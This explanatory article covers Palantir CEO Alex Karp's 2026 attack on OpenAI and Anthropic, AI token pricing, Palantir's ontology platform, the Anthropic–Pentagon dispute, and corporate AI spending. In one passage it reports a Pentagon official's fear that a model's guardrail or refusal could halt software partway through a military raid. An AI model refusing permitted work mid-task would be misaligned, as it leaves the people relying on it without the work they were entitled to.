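# Palantir CEO Alex Karp's July 2026 attack on OpenAI and Anthropic

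## What Palantir and the AI labs sell

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells data software to governments, armed forces and large businesses. On 1 July 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, went on CNBC to discuss a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. He instead accused OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, of charging businesses for worthless output while taking the know-how that gives those businesses their edge. Palantir's shares rose about 9% that day and those of other AI companies dipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data*. Axios, in *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026), linked his remarks to a shift among American companies towards cheaper Chinese models.

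OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. Palantir sells software that connects models to a customer's own records, and it gets those models from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three ways to reach a model

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. The simplest product a business can buy from them is a subscription, where the employer pays for its employees' ChatGPT or Claude accounts. Anthropic offers its strongest generally available model, Claude Fable 5.2, on plans from Pro up to Team and Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

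A business that wants to use a model in its own software connects through an API (application programming interface), which lets the software send text to the model and get text back. It can also reach the same models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose clouds may already hold its data. Depending on the arrangement, either the cloud company sets the price and bills the business, or the lab measures usage and sends the total to the cloud company's marketplace.

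Subscriptions used to let customers avoid paying by usage, but that is less true now. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* covers ChatGPT Enterprise agreements under which the company charges for the amount of text its models process, rather than by the message as it did before.

### Tokens and a worked bill

The unit on the meter is the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000. The labs charge one rate for input tokens (everything the customer's software sends) and a higher one for output tokens (everything the model generates). They also give a steep discount on cached input, which is text the model has processed recently and the provider has kept ready for reuse. These were the standard prices per million tokens in late November 2026, from Anthropic's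 list and OpenAI's *Flagship models*:

| Model | Lab | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

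The bill is input tokens times the input price, plus output tokens times the output price. Suppose an employee pastes in a document a little longer than a web page and asks for a summary. The input is 3,000 tokens and the output is 500. On Fable 5.2 or Astra, the input costs 2.4 cents and the output costs 2 cents, for a total of 4.4 cents. The same request costs 1.1 cents on Sol.

Current models usually generate intermediate text, known as reasoning tokens, before the answer. Fish (2026), in *Alex Karp was right*, complains that Anthropic bills for all of this text even when the customer sees none of it. (Fish runs Ditto, a data-software company, and had just moved it off Anthropic's models.) If the summary takes 2,000 reasoning tokens, they add 8 cents and raise the bill to 12.4 cents, nearly three times as much for the same visible answer. Setting a model to think harder doesn't change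 the price per token, as OpenAI notes, but it can increase the number of tokens.

Agents cost more. An agent is a model running in a loop. Software calls the model, carries out the step its output specifies, such as opening a file or running a search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Each call sends the whole conversation again. In *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, a guide from the software company Upstash, Oz concludes that the bill grows with the square of the session's length.

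A 20-call job on Fable 5.2 costs $5.04 if it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents and each call adds 2,000 more (500 from the model and 1,500 from the tool). The first call reads 10,000 tokens and the last reads 48,000. Over the whole job, the model reads 580,000 tokens, which costs $4.64, and writes 10,000, which costs $0.40. The same job with 40 calls costs $16.48, more than three times as much for twice the calls.

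With caching, the cost grows roughly in line with the number of calls. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store Fable 5.2 input for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back, so the 20-call job costs about $0.99 and the 40-call job about $2.05. Oz's square law applies mostly to customers who leave caching off, or whose agents wait on slow tools long enough for the cache to expire.

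In Anthropic's own, less expensive example, an hour of coding on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58, or about $0.43 with caching. One agent is cheap in either example, but running many leads to large bills. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate more than a thousand agents at once. A thousand copies of the 20-call job would cost about $990 with caching and $5,040 without.

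Prices per token are also a slightly misleading guide to prices per page. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude models from 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older models did. The price also doesn't depend on whether the answer was useful, which is the feature Karp attacked.

### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it learned in training, and answering a question does not change them. A customer's text can affect a lab's weights only if the lab keeps the text and later trains on it. The accusation that the labs absorb their customers' know-how therefore depends on what the labs store and what their contracts let them do with it.

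Claude and the GPT-6 models are closed. The labs keep the weights on machines that they or their cloud partners run, and customers send text in and get text back. Customers cannot copy a model or keep using a version after the lab retires it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and modify it. Examples include Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron, OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and several Chinese families, such as DeepSeek and Kimi. A company that runs one on its own machines pays for chips, power and staff instead of paying a lab by the token, and its text stays on those machines. It can also train the model further on its own records and keep the resulting weights. The software start-up Cursor did something similar when it built its latest model on top of Kimi 2.5, according to Axios.

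Using an open-weight model does not guarantee any of that privacy, though. Many customers rent these models from a hosting company, which then receives their text.

### Foundry, AIP and the ontology

Palantir sells about as much to governments as to businesses. In the first quarter of 2026, governments accounted for $858 million of its $1.633 billion in revenue, according to BTW Media. Its main products are Foundry, which combines an organisation's data and lets staff build applications on it; Gotham, for defence and intelligence work; and the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to the other two.

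The ontology, Palantir's name for a structured map of a customer's organisation, holds these together. A large manufacturer keeps its data in dozens of systems that are inconsistent with one another. One database might hold a row with a code and a date. In the ontology, that row becomes an object, a shipment, with properties such as its contents and expected arrival, and with links to the supplier, the plant due to receive it and the customer orders that depend on it. Palantir's *Ontology building* compares the result to a "digital twin" of the organisation.

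A good database could do much of this. The ontology also includes what people do with the data. In *Connecting AI to Decisions with the Palantir Ontology*, Palantir's chief architect, Krishnaswamy, breaks any decision into data, logic and action. The logic is the forecasts, optimisers and business rules that the customer already uses. Actions are changes such as rerouting a shipment or closing a work order. The customer defines each kind of action in advance, including which objects it edits, what else it triggers and who may use it. Krishnaswamy calls the objects the nouns of the enterprise and the actions its verbs.

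Building all this is slow work. Palantir sends forward deployed engineers to work inside the customer's organisation, where they map its data, design the actions, set up permissions and try to get staff to change their habits. Karp credits these engineers with much of Palantir's success. The customer keeps ownership of the data and responsibility for the decisions. Palantir processes patient data on behalf of England's National Health Service, for instance, and may not use it to train a model.

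### One late shipment

Say a planner at that manufacturer learns that a load of raw material will arrive four days late. The planner opens an AIP application and asks which orders are at risk and whether another route would help. The application finds the shipment in the ontology and follows its links to the plant, the production runs and the customers. It fetches only the records the planner has permission to see. Palantir's customers can set these permissions down to a single cell of a table, so a planner might see quantities and dates but no profit margins. The same permissions apply to the model, according to Krishnaswamy.

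The application then combines the question, the records and a list of tools the model can call into a prompt, and sends it to whichever model the customer has chosen. Requests to Claude or GPT go to someone else's servers. Palantir's *LLM provider compatible APIs* describes proxy endpoints through which Foundry can pass these requests, adding usage limits, data controls and a usage record. The model may well respond first with a request to run the company's own routing optimiser. Palantir's software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Each call adds to the metered token usage.

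After a few passes, the model proposes bringing two pallets from another warehouse and moving one production run to Thursday. AIP stages the plan as a scenario, a sandboxed version of the affected part of the ontology, where the planner can see what else the plan would disrupt. If the planner approves, the action writes the new instructions back into the systems that run the warehouse, the accounts and the production schedule. A log can record who changed what, and when. Customers can let an automation they trust skip human review, but in Krishnaswamy's example, by default the AI only stages a change.

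Privacy is weakest when customer data is sent to the model. On CNBC, Karp argued that the ontology makes a language model safe because the model "doesn't touch your underlying data", according to the transcript, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026). That seems right about the database as a whole, but it cannot be right about the records in the prompt, which the model has to process to produce a plan. With a closed model, the ontology reduces how much customer data an outside provider receives, perhaps by a great deal, but the provider still receives some.

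Krishnaswamy's version of this story describes a supplier failure at a fictional medical equipment maker, and everything goes well. BTW Media focuses more on how such systems decay. Two sites fill in the same field differently, or the permissions still reflect last year's teams, and after some months the map no longer matches the business. Keeping it accurate is an ongoing cost that token bills don't include.

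### Palantir's models come from elsewhere

Palantir says it trains no models of its own and only uses other companies', Tom's Hardware reported. Palantir's *Supported LLMs* lists the models that work in AIP. In November 2026, more than four months after Karp's interview, the list still included dozens of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with others from Google, xAI and Meta. Customers could get Claude Opus 5.5 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Palantir also hosts some open-weight models itself, including versions of Llama and Nemotron and both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models.

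Palantir describes AIP as model-agnostic, and customers can switch between models or connect their own. Palantir therefore depends more on having good models available than on any single lab, though losing one supplier can still hurt it. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, treated Anthropic's quarrel with the US Department of Defense early in 2026 as a danger to Palantir too.

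### What Karp means by alpha

In finance, alpha is the return an investor earns above the market's. Karp uses the word for whatever earns a business that extra return, in practice its data, processes and know-how. For the manufacturer with the late shipment, alpha would include knowing which substitute material works, which customers will accept a delay, and what the planners tried last time.

A working ontology holds much of this in written form. Krishnaswamy calls it decision data, meaning the context of each choice, the options people considered and what followed. Palantir's customers can train models further on the decisions of thousands of employees. Once a company has done that, part of its alpha is in the model's weights, and it matters very much who controls them.

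This may be why Karp pairs the two words when he accuses the labs of "stealing the weights and alpha" of businesses. The phrase is odd if taken literally, because a company that only rents Claude or GPT has no weights of its own to lose. Tom's Hardware reads it more loosely, as covering a customer's processes, its data and the connections within that data. On that reading, the charge is about what the labs do with prompts and answers.

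## How Palantir and the labs became rivals, 2024 to May 2026

In November 2024, twenty months before Karp's CNBC interview, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to sell Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and AWS supplied the cloud and the service that ran them. Palantir supplied AIP and a hosting environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the US military's standard for cloud systems that hold secret data.

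Few companies had that accreditation. Anthropic got its models onto classified networks, and Palantir could offer one of the strongest models then available to customers who couldn't connect to a lab over the internet.

Palantir also used the partnership to advertise what Claude could do for businesses. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had built 78 agents on AIP and Claude and cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This example is hard to reconcile with Karp's later complaint about worthless tokens, because the agents used Anthropic's tokens, though Palantir could argue that AIP deserves the credit.

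Over the next year Anthropic built its own relationship with the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The military began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. In July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the Pentagon still used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’* (2026).

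### The "all lawful uses" clause

The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contracts, because it could not directly see how the military used the model and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

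In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an equivalent clause.

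Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the law on surveillance is out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon with the research.

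Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he wouldn't let any company dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said, as an example, that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, having to phone a supplier during an operation would be a real burden, even if the requirement applied to only two kinds of use.

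Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later.

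OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon followed within hours. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes it as similar to the one Anthropic had. A senior OpenAI robotics engineer resigned, citing surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorisation. In a memo that leaked the following week, Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI hastily updated its contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

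The Pentagon also brought in Elon Musk's xAI. Michael said he wanted all the labs, on the same terms, so that the military would never again depend on just one.

### What Anthropic asked Palantir

Michael traces the Pentagon's alarm to a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens. Soon afterwards, at a regular check-in, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon.

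Michael said he then told Hegseth he was worried that a guardrail or refusal could stop the software partway through the next raid and leave American troops at risk, and that the Pentagon had no alternative ready.

An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that this account was false and that the company had talked to its partners only about routine technical matters. Amodei also denied it to Hegseth in person. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested in court that there had been a misunderstanding, but press reports it submitted as evidence said it had raised concerns with Palantir.

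The government's evidence on this point is thin. The judge in California noted that the government's records didn't show whether the Anthropic official was asking about Claude's abilities, the legality of the raid or its morality. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic didn't object to that use. It seems at least as likely that the official's question was misread as that it was a protest. Either way, a Palantir executive had reported Anthropic, a Palantir supplier, to a customer the two companies shared.

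### Palantir loses Claude and keeps Maven

Hegseth's announcement barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have made Palantir choose between working for the Pentagon and offering Claude to its business customers. The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Palantir still offered Claude to other customers in November.

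The narrower ban affected Maven Smart System, Palantir's best-known military product. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) explains that Maven takes in data from many sources, picks out points of military interest and speeds up intelligence analysis and targeting. US forces were using it in their campaign against Iran at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

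Replacing Claude in Maven would probably take both engineering work and testing. Startmag's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty* reports that two people familiar with the system told Reuters it used multiple prompts and workflows. Engineers often have to rewrite and retest prompts when they change models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers had also tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and they would presumably test a replacement too.

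However, people at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up only about 10% to 20% of one of the company's custom applications. It isn't clear what that percentage measures, and Palantir's staff have an interest in giving a low figure. But it fits AIP's design, in which the model is only one part.

Maven's position ended up stronger. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Three days later Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Pentagon would make Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the rest of the military to adopt. Palantir lost a supplier because of the ban, but kept the contract that Gioino had feared for.

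### What Karp said in March

Karp sided with the Pentagon. At a summit that the venture capital firm a16z held in early March, he warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military, it was inviting the government to nationalise its technology. Gioino reported that Karp used a slur for anyone who didn't see this coming.

Karp was calmer on 12 March, at Palantir's conference. He told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs [large language models]," and said the company was still in the middle of the dispute. He said there had never been a sense that the Pentagon would use these products on Americans. He wanted the military to have "wide license" to use them against foreign adversaries, arguing that China, Russia and Iran would build the same tools anyway. He favoured limits on their use by domestic agencies, and thought technology companies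 should agree on those limits together.

This puts Karp fairly close to Amodei on domestic surveillance. If the Pentagon really had no plans to use Claude on Americans, Anthropic's clause would barely have constrained it. Karp and Amodei differed on whether a supplier may write such a limit into a military contract. According to Albergotti, Palantir doesn't try to control how the US government uses its technology, as a matter of principle.

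Karp's case against the labs in March was therefore political. In Fortune's accounts of his two appearances, he did not accuse the labs of overcharging businesses or taking their know-how.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. It won in California on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the judge found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

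On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That case concerned a broader procurement law from 2018. The judges ruled two to one that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive, according to Bot Mutiny. The dissenting judge argued that "manipulate" should imply deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

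The two courts also disagreed about how much control a lab keeps over a model after delivering it. Anthropic showed in California that it cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on the military's systems. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever.

I think both are right, and the same facts describe Palantir's position.

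A copy of Claude that Palantir already hosts in a sealed government environment will keep working even if Anthropic objects to how it is used, but Palantir depends on Anthropic for the next, better version.

### The labs take up Palantir's method

Michael also said the Pentagon depended on Claude because Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while other AI companies had been slower to win over large organisations by sending them forward deployed engineers. By early 2026, then, Anthropic was using Palantir's signature method at one of Palantir's main customers.

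OpenAI moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it launched Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents that work with their existing systems. Frontier was similar to Palantir's AIP. Such platforms still need people to install them, and in May both labs set up companies to provide those people.

Anthropic went first, on 4 May. Its *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The venture serves mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. In Anthropic's example, engineers learn from the clinicians and IT staff of a group of medical practices where paperwork piles up, then build tools that fit the way they already work.

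The venture has $1.5 billion in backing, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026), though Anthropic's announcement gives no figure. Anthropic leaves most of the work for the largest companies to consulting partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Even so, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (2026) describes the new company as a direct competitor to the big consulting firms.

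A week later OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion in initial investment. OpenAI controls the company and owns a majority of it. The private equity firm TPG leads a group of 19 partners that includes the consultancies McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini.

Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports terms that OpenAI left out. The deal valued the business at $10 billion before the new money went in. Investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% in exchange for a cap on their profits, which makes their stake look a bit like a loan. OpenAI was apparently willing to pay a high price to build an engineering force quickly.

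Much of that force comes from acquisitions. OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm whose clients include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. Tomoro has about 150 forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists. On 8 July, a week after Karp's interview, Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported a second purchase. Northslope's founders came from Palantir, and the Deployment Company would have hundreds of engineers after the deal. OpenAI didn't disclose the price, and both purchases still needed regulatory approval when OpenAI announced them.

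### Where the offerings overlap

| Function | Palantir | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | None | GPT models | Claude models |
| Models offered to customers | Dozens, from several labs | OpenAI's own | Claude |
| Connecting models to company data | The ontology and AIP | Frontier, and systems that engineers build for each customer | Systems that engineers build for each customer |
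| Engineers inside the customer | Its own forward deployed engineers | About 150 with Tomoro, hundreds with Northslope | The joint venture's engineers and Anthropic's own staff |
| Main customers for this work | Governments and large businesses | Businesses, including those its investors own or advise | Mid-sized companies |
| Classified military work | Hosts models in its own accredited environment | Agreement with the Pentagon since February 2026 | Excluded from Pentagon systems, pending appeal |

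The overlap is greatest in the engineering. A Deployment Company project begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's leaders then help choose a few workflows, and engineers work inside the organisation to connect OpenAI's models to its data, tools, controls and business processes. This description could also fit Palantir's work. If language models make up only 10% to 20% of a Palantir application, the labs are now competing for much of the rest.

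The labs' new companies start behind Palantir, though. Palantir's engineers adapt a finished product for each customer, while both labs' companies promise systems tailored to each organisation, which take longer to repeat. OpenAI expects to close some of that gap over time. It wrote that the Deployment Company would help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and apply them at other organisations.

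That is an ordinary ambition for a consulting business, and a pattern needn't contain any customer's data. But a manufacturer that has spent years learning to handle late shipments might not want its methods used to help other manufacturers.

The companies' government work overlaps less. OpenAI has its agreement with the Pentagon, but Palantir has Maven, its own accredited hosting and long experience with classified systems. Anthropic's venture targets smaller customers than Palantir usually serves, so the two may rarely bid for the same contract.

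Palantir can also install whichever model does a job most cheaply, while a lab's engineers have little reason to recommend a competitor's. Palantir's engineers have their own bias toward the ontology, since a company that has moved its data and decisions into it will find it hard to leave. The labs know what their next models will be able to do. OpenAI promises customers systems built with those models in mind, while Palantir has to wait for the labs to release them.

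## Rising AI bills and Karp's complaints in June 2026

Businesses were complaining about the cost of AI well before Karp called them livid. In April 2026 Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year, and other large customers soon reported similar problems. In June Karp took up their complaint, first in front of Palantir's customers and then on CNBC.

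### Tokenmaxxing

Some of the spending was deliberate. That spring, Silicon Valley employers encouraged "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible and treating the volume as a sign of productivity. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user accounted for about 281 billion of them.

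Munis prices the top user's tokens at more than $1.4 million, using a rate of $5 per million for Claude Opus 4.6. The real cost was probably much lower because cached input is discounted. Even at a tenth of that rate, one employee's tokens would have cost Meta about $140,000 in a month.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among the most vocal promoters of heavy AI use. In March he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called such spending "easy money" and said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive.

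Huang sells the chips that many of these models run on, so he gains when people use more tokens. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, where staff were competing to use the most tokens, had also invested heavily in the technology.

Most managers counted tokens simply because they wanted staff to adopt the new tools, and tokens are easy to count, whereas hardly any company has a daily measure of useful work. A low count shows who hasn't tried the tools, but a high count is harder to interpret because it could come from an engineer running several agents on a difficult problem or from one agent repeating the same steps without progress.

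Some employees inflated their AI usage once they knew it was being tracked. Amazon staff used the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune relayed in May. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, described developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens because they treated the usage figures as targets.

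### The budgets run out

Uber became the standard example of what this could cost. It had ranked its software engineers by AI use, and about 95% of its engineers were using tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. Uber spent its yearly AI budget in four months, and Neppalli Naga said he was "back to the drawing board".

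An exhausted budget doesn't prove waste, because Uber's engineers may have adopted a useful tool faster than planned. Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, made a more damaging remark in May, when he said he couldn't connect the rising use of Claude Code to a rise in useful features for customers: "That link is not there yet." He acknowledged that Uber might be shipping more without being able to show it, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). Earlier that month, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had said that AI was giving employees "superpowers".

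Uber then capped each employee's token spending on coding agents at $1,500 a month. At $5 per million tokens, that buys 300 million, about a thousandth of what Meta's top user consumed in a month. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had also reduced its cost per token.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal operations, had used up its full-year budget for Anthropic's tools by mid-May. Its chief digital information officer, Kellie Romack, told The Information that she couldn't predict what the company would pay for the rest of the year. Anthropic didn't automatically show customers which employees were using which tools, or how much, so she had trouble finding the tokenmaxxers. Romack said that software companies such as SAP, Microsoft and ServiceNow supply this data.

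On 1 June Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, said he was "absolutely" worried about how much its own teams were spending on AI. Three days later The Information reported that Snowflake had used layoffs to force its software engineers to adopt AI tools.

Changes in pricing made this worse. Anthropic had moved business customers towards paying for what they used, so an employer could pay more when an engineer left an agent running overnight, which wouldn't happen under a flat fee. According to Angelo, the research firm Gartner expects corporate AI to stay expensive even as the price of a token falls, partly because agents use so many tokens.

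### How companies cut back

In early June, The Information described how companies were reducing their AI bills. Snowflake and the security company Palo Alto Networks used cheaper models for simpler tasks. Many companies had built routers, programs that read a request and pick a model for it, so that summarising an email didn't use the most expensive one. UiPath, which makes automation software, cut the cost of some tasks by more than 90% by prompting models to think less.

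Some other companies set token limits that employees could exceed only with a manager's approval. The security company Zscaler gave OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to its engineers but not its salespeople. The drug maker Novo Nordisk found that plain Excel was cheaper and more reliable than Claude for one analysis of old clinical trial data, though it still used Claude heavily for other work. The snack maker Mars chose Google's Gemini because Google agreed to a flat fee for most of its roughly 62,000 users.

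These measures are hard to reconcile with Karp's July claim that the tokens create no value. The companies were trying to stop paying top prices for easy work, and they kept paying for the rest. Microsoft went further and reportedly began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May, but it was moving its engineers to its own GitHub Copilot CLI.

On 11 June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts, partly because it expected Anthropic to make them too, but had not yet decided. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called costs "a huge issue", according to Quartz (2026). Both labs were losing money and preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors already worried about how easily customers could switch between the two.

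### Palantir's customer event on 4 June

Palantir held its latest customer conference, AIPCon 10, outside San Francisco on 4 June. Palantir (2026) had promised demonstrations by customers including Hertz, the US Department of Agriculture and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Karp warned customers there against buying directly from the labs.

He told them they would find that a lab doesn't "care about you at all", and that they would pay a lot for tokens and struggle to understand how the product helped them. Bratton (2026), in *Palantir CEO Pounces On Anthropic Spending Backlash*, contrasts this with Palantir's offering of engineers who build applications on models from several labs, with a display of how much each model costs for each task. This offering would have addressed Romack's complaint fairly directly.

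Ted Mabrey, who runs Palantir's commercial business, told Bratton that the six weeks since Neppalli Naga's interview had brought an "explosion" in the number of customers worried about token costs. Mabrey gave no figures and had a product to sell to those customers, but his account fits what Uber, ServiceNow and Snowflake had said themselves. It also suggests that Uber's admission made it easier for other companies to raise the subject.

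Bratton had also heard complaints about Palantir's prices. Its software can cost a large company tens of millions of dollars a year, though Mabrey and several customers said it was worth the money. Kirkland & Ellis said an application it had built with Palantir drafts documents for private fundraising deals in minutes instead of days. The underlying model, supplied by an AI lab, presumably accounts for part of the time saved.

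Customers were not abandoning the labs either. Anthropic projected $11 billion in revenue for that quarter alone, while Palantir projected about $7.7 billion for the whole year, up about 70%.

Karp was cruder at the event in an interview with TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI had recently bought. NDTV reported that he compared heavy AI use to a pornography addiction, with people "just sitting there all day". He said Palantir had a product to help people quit but gave only its obscene internal nickname, and according to Gizmodo the interview never returned to what the product does. On the same show he told executives to stop boasting about replacing workers with AI. Fore (2026) summarised this as a political warning that workers and voters would turn against the industry.

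### The CNBC interview of 10 June

Six days later Karp spoke to CNBC's Sara Eisen for about 20 minutes. Palantir's shares had fallen by more than 14% in a week, against 4.5% for the S&P 500, according to the Miami Herald's *Palantir CEO takes pointed shot at Anthropic*. Eisen told him that Wall Street's biggest question about Palantir was whether the labs could replicate what it does.

Karp replied that nobody who runs a large business was worried about that. In private, he said, "every single enterprise we deal with is unhappy" with the labs. In the transcript, *Alex Karp* (2026), he also joked that Palantir had debated paying potential customers to visit a lab first, because they "come out of there screaming" that the labs only want them to use more tokens.

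These businesses deal with Palantir, and many presumably came to it because something else hadn't worked. A company content with Claude Code has less reason to contact Palantir. Karp's claim is therefore weak evidence about the labs' customers in general, even if it is accurate about the people he meets.

Karp attributed their unhappiness to the probabilistic answers that language models give. He argued that such answers are fine in a field like investing, where being right slightly more than half the time pays, but not good enough for a manufacturer that needs a particular part, or for a missile. He concluded that, at least for the next seven years, "the implementation is where the value is", meaning the software and engineering that make a model dependable inside a particular organisation.

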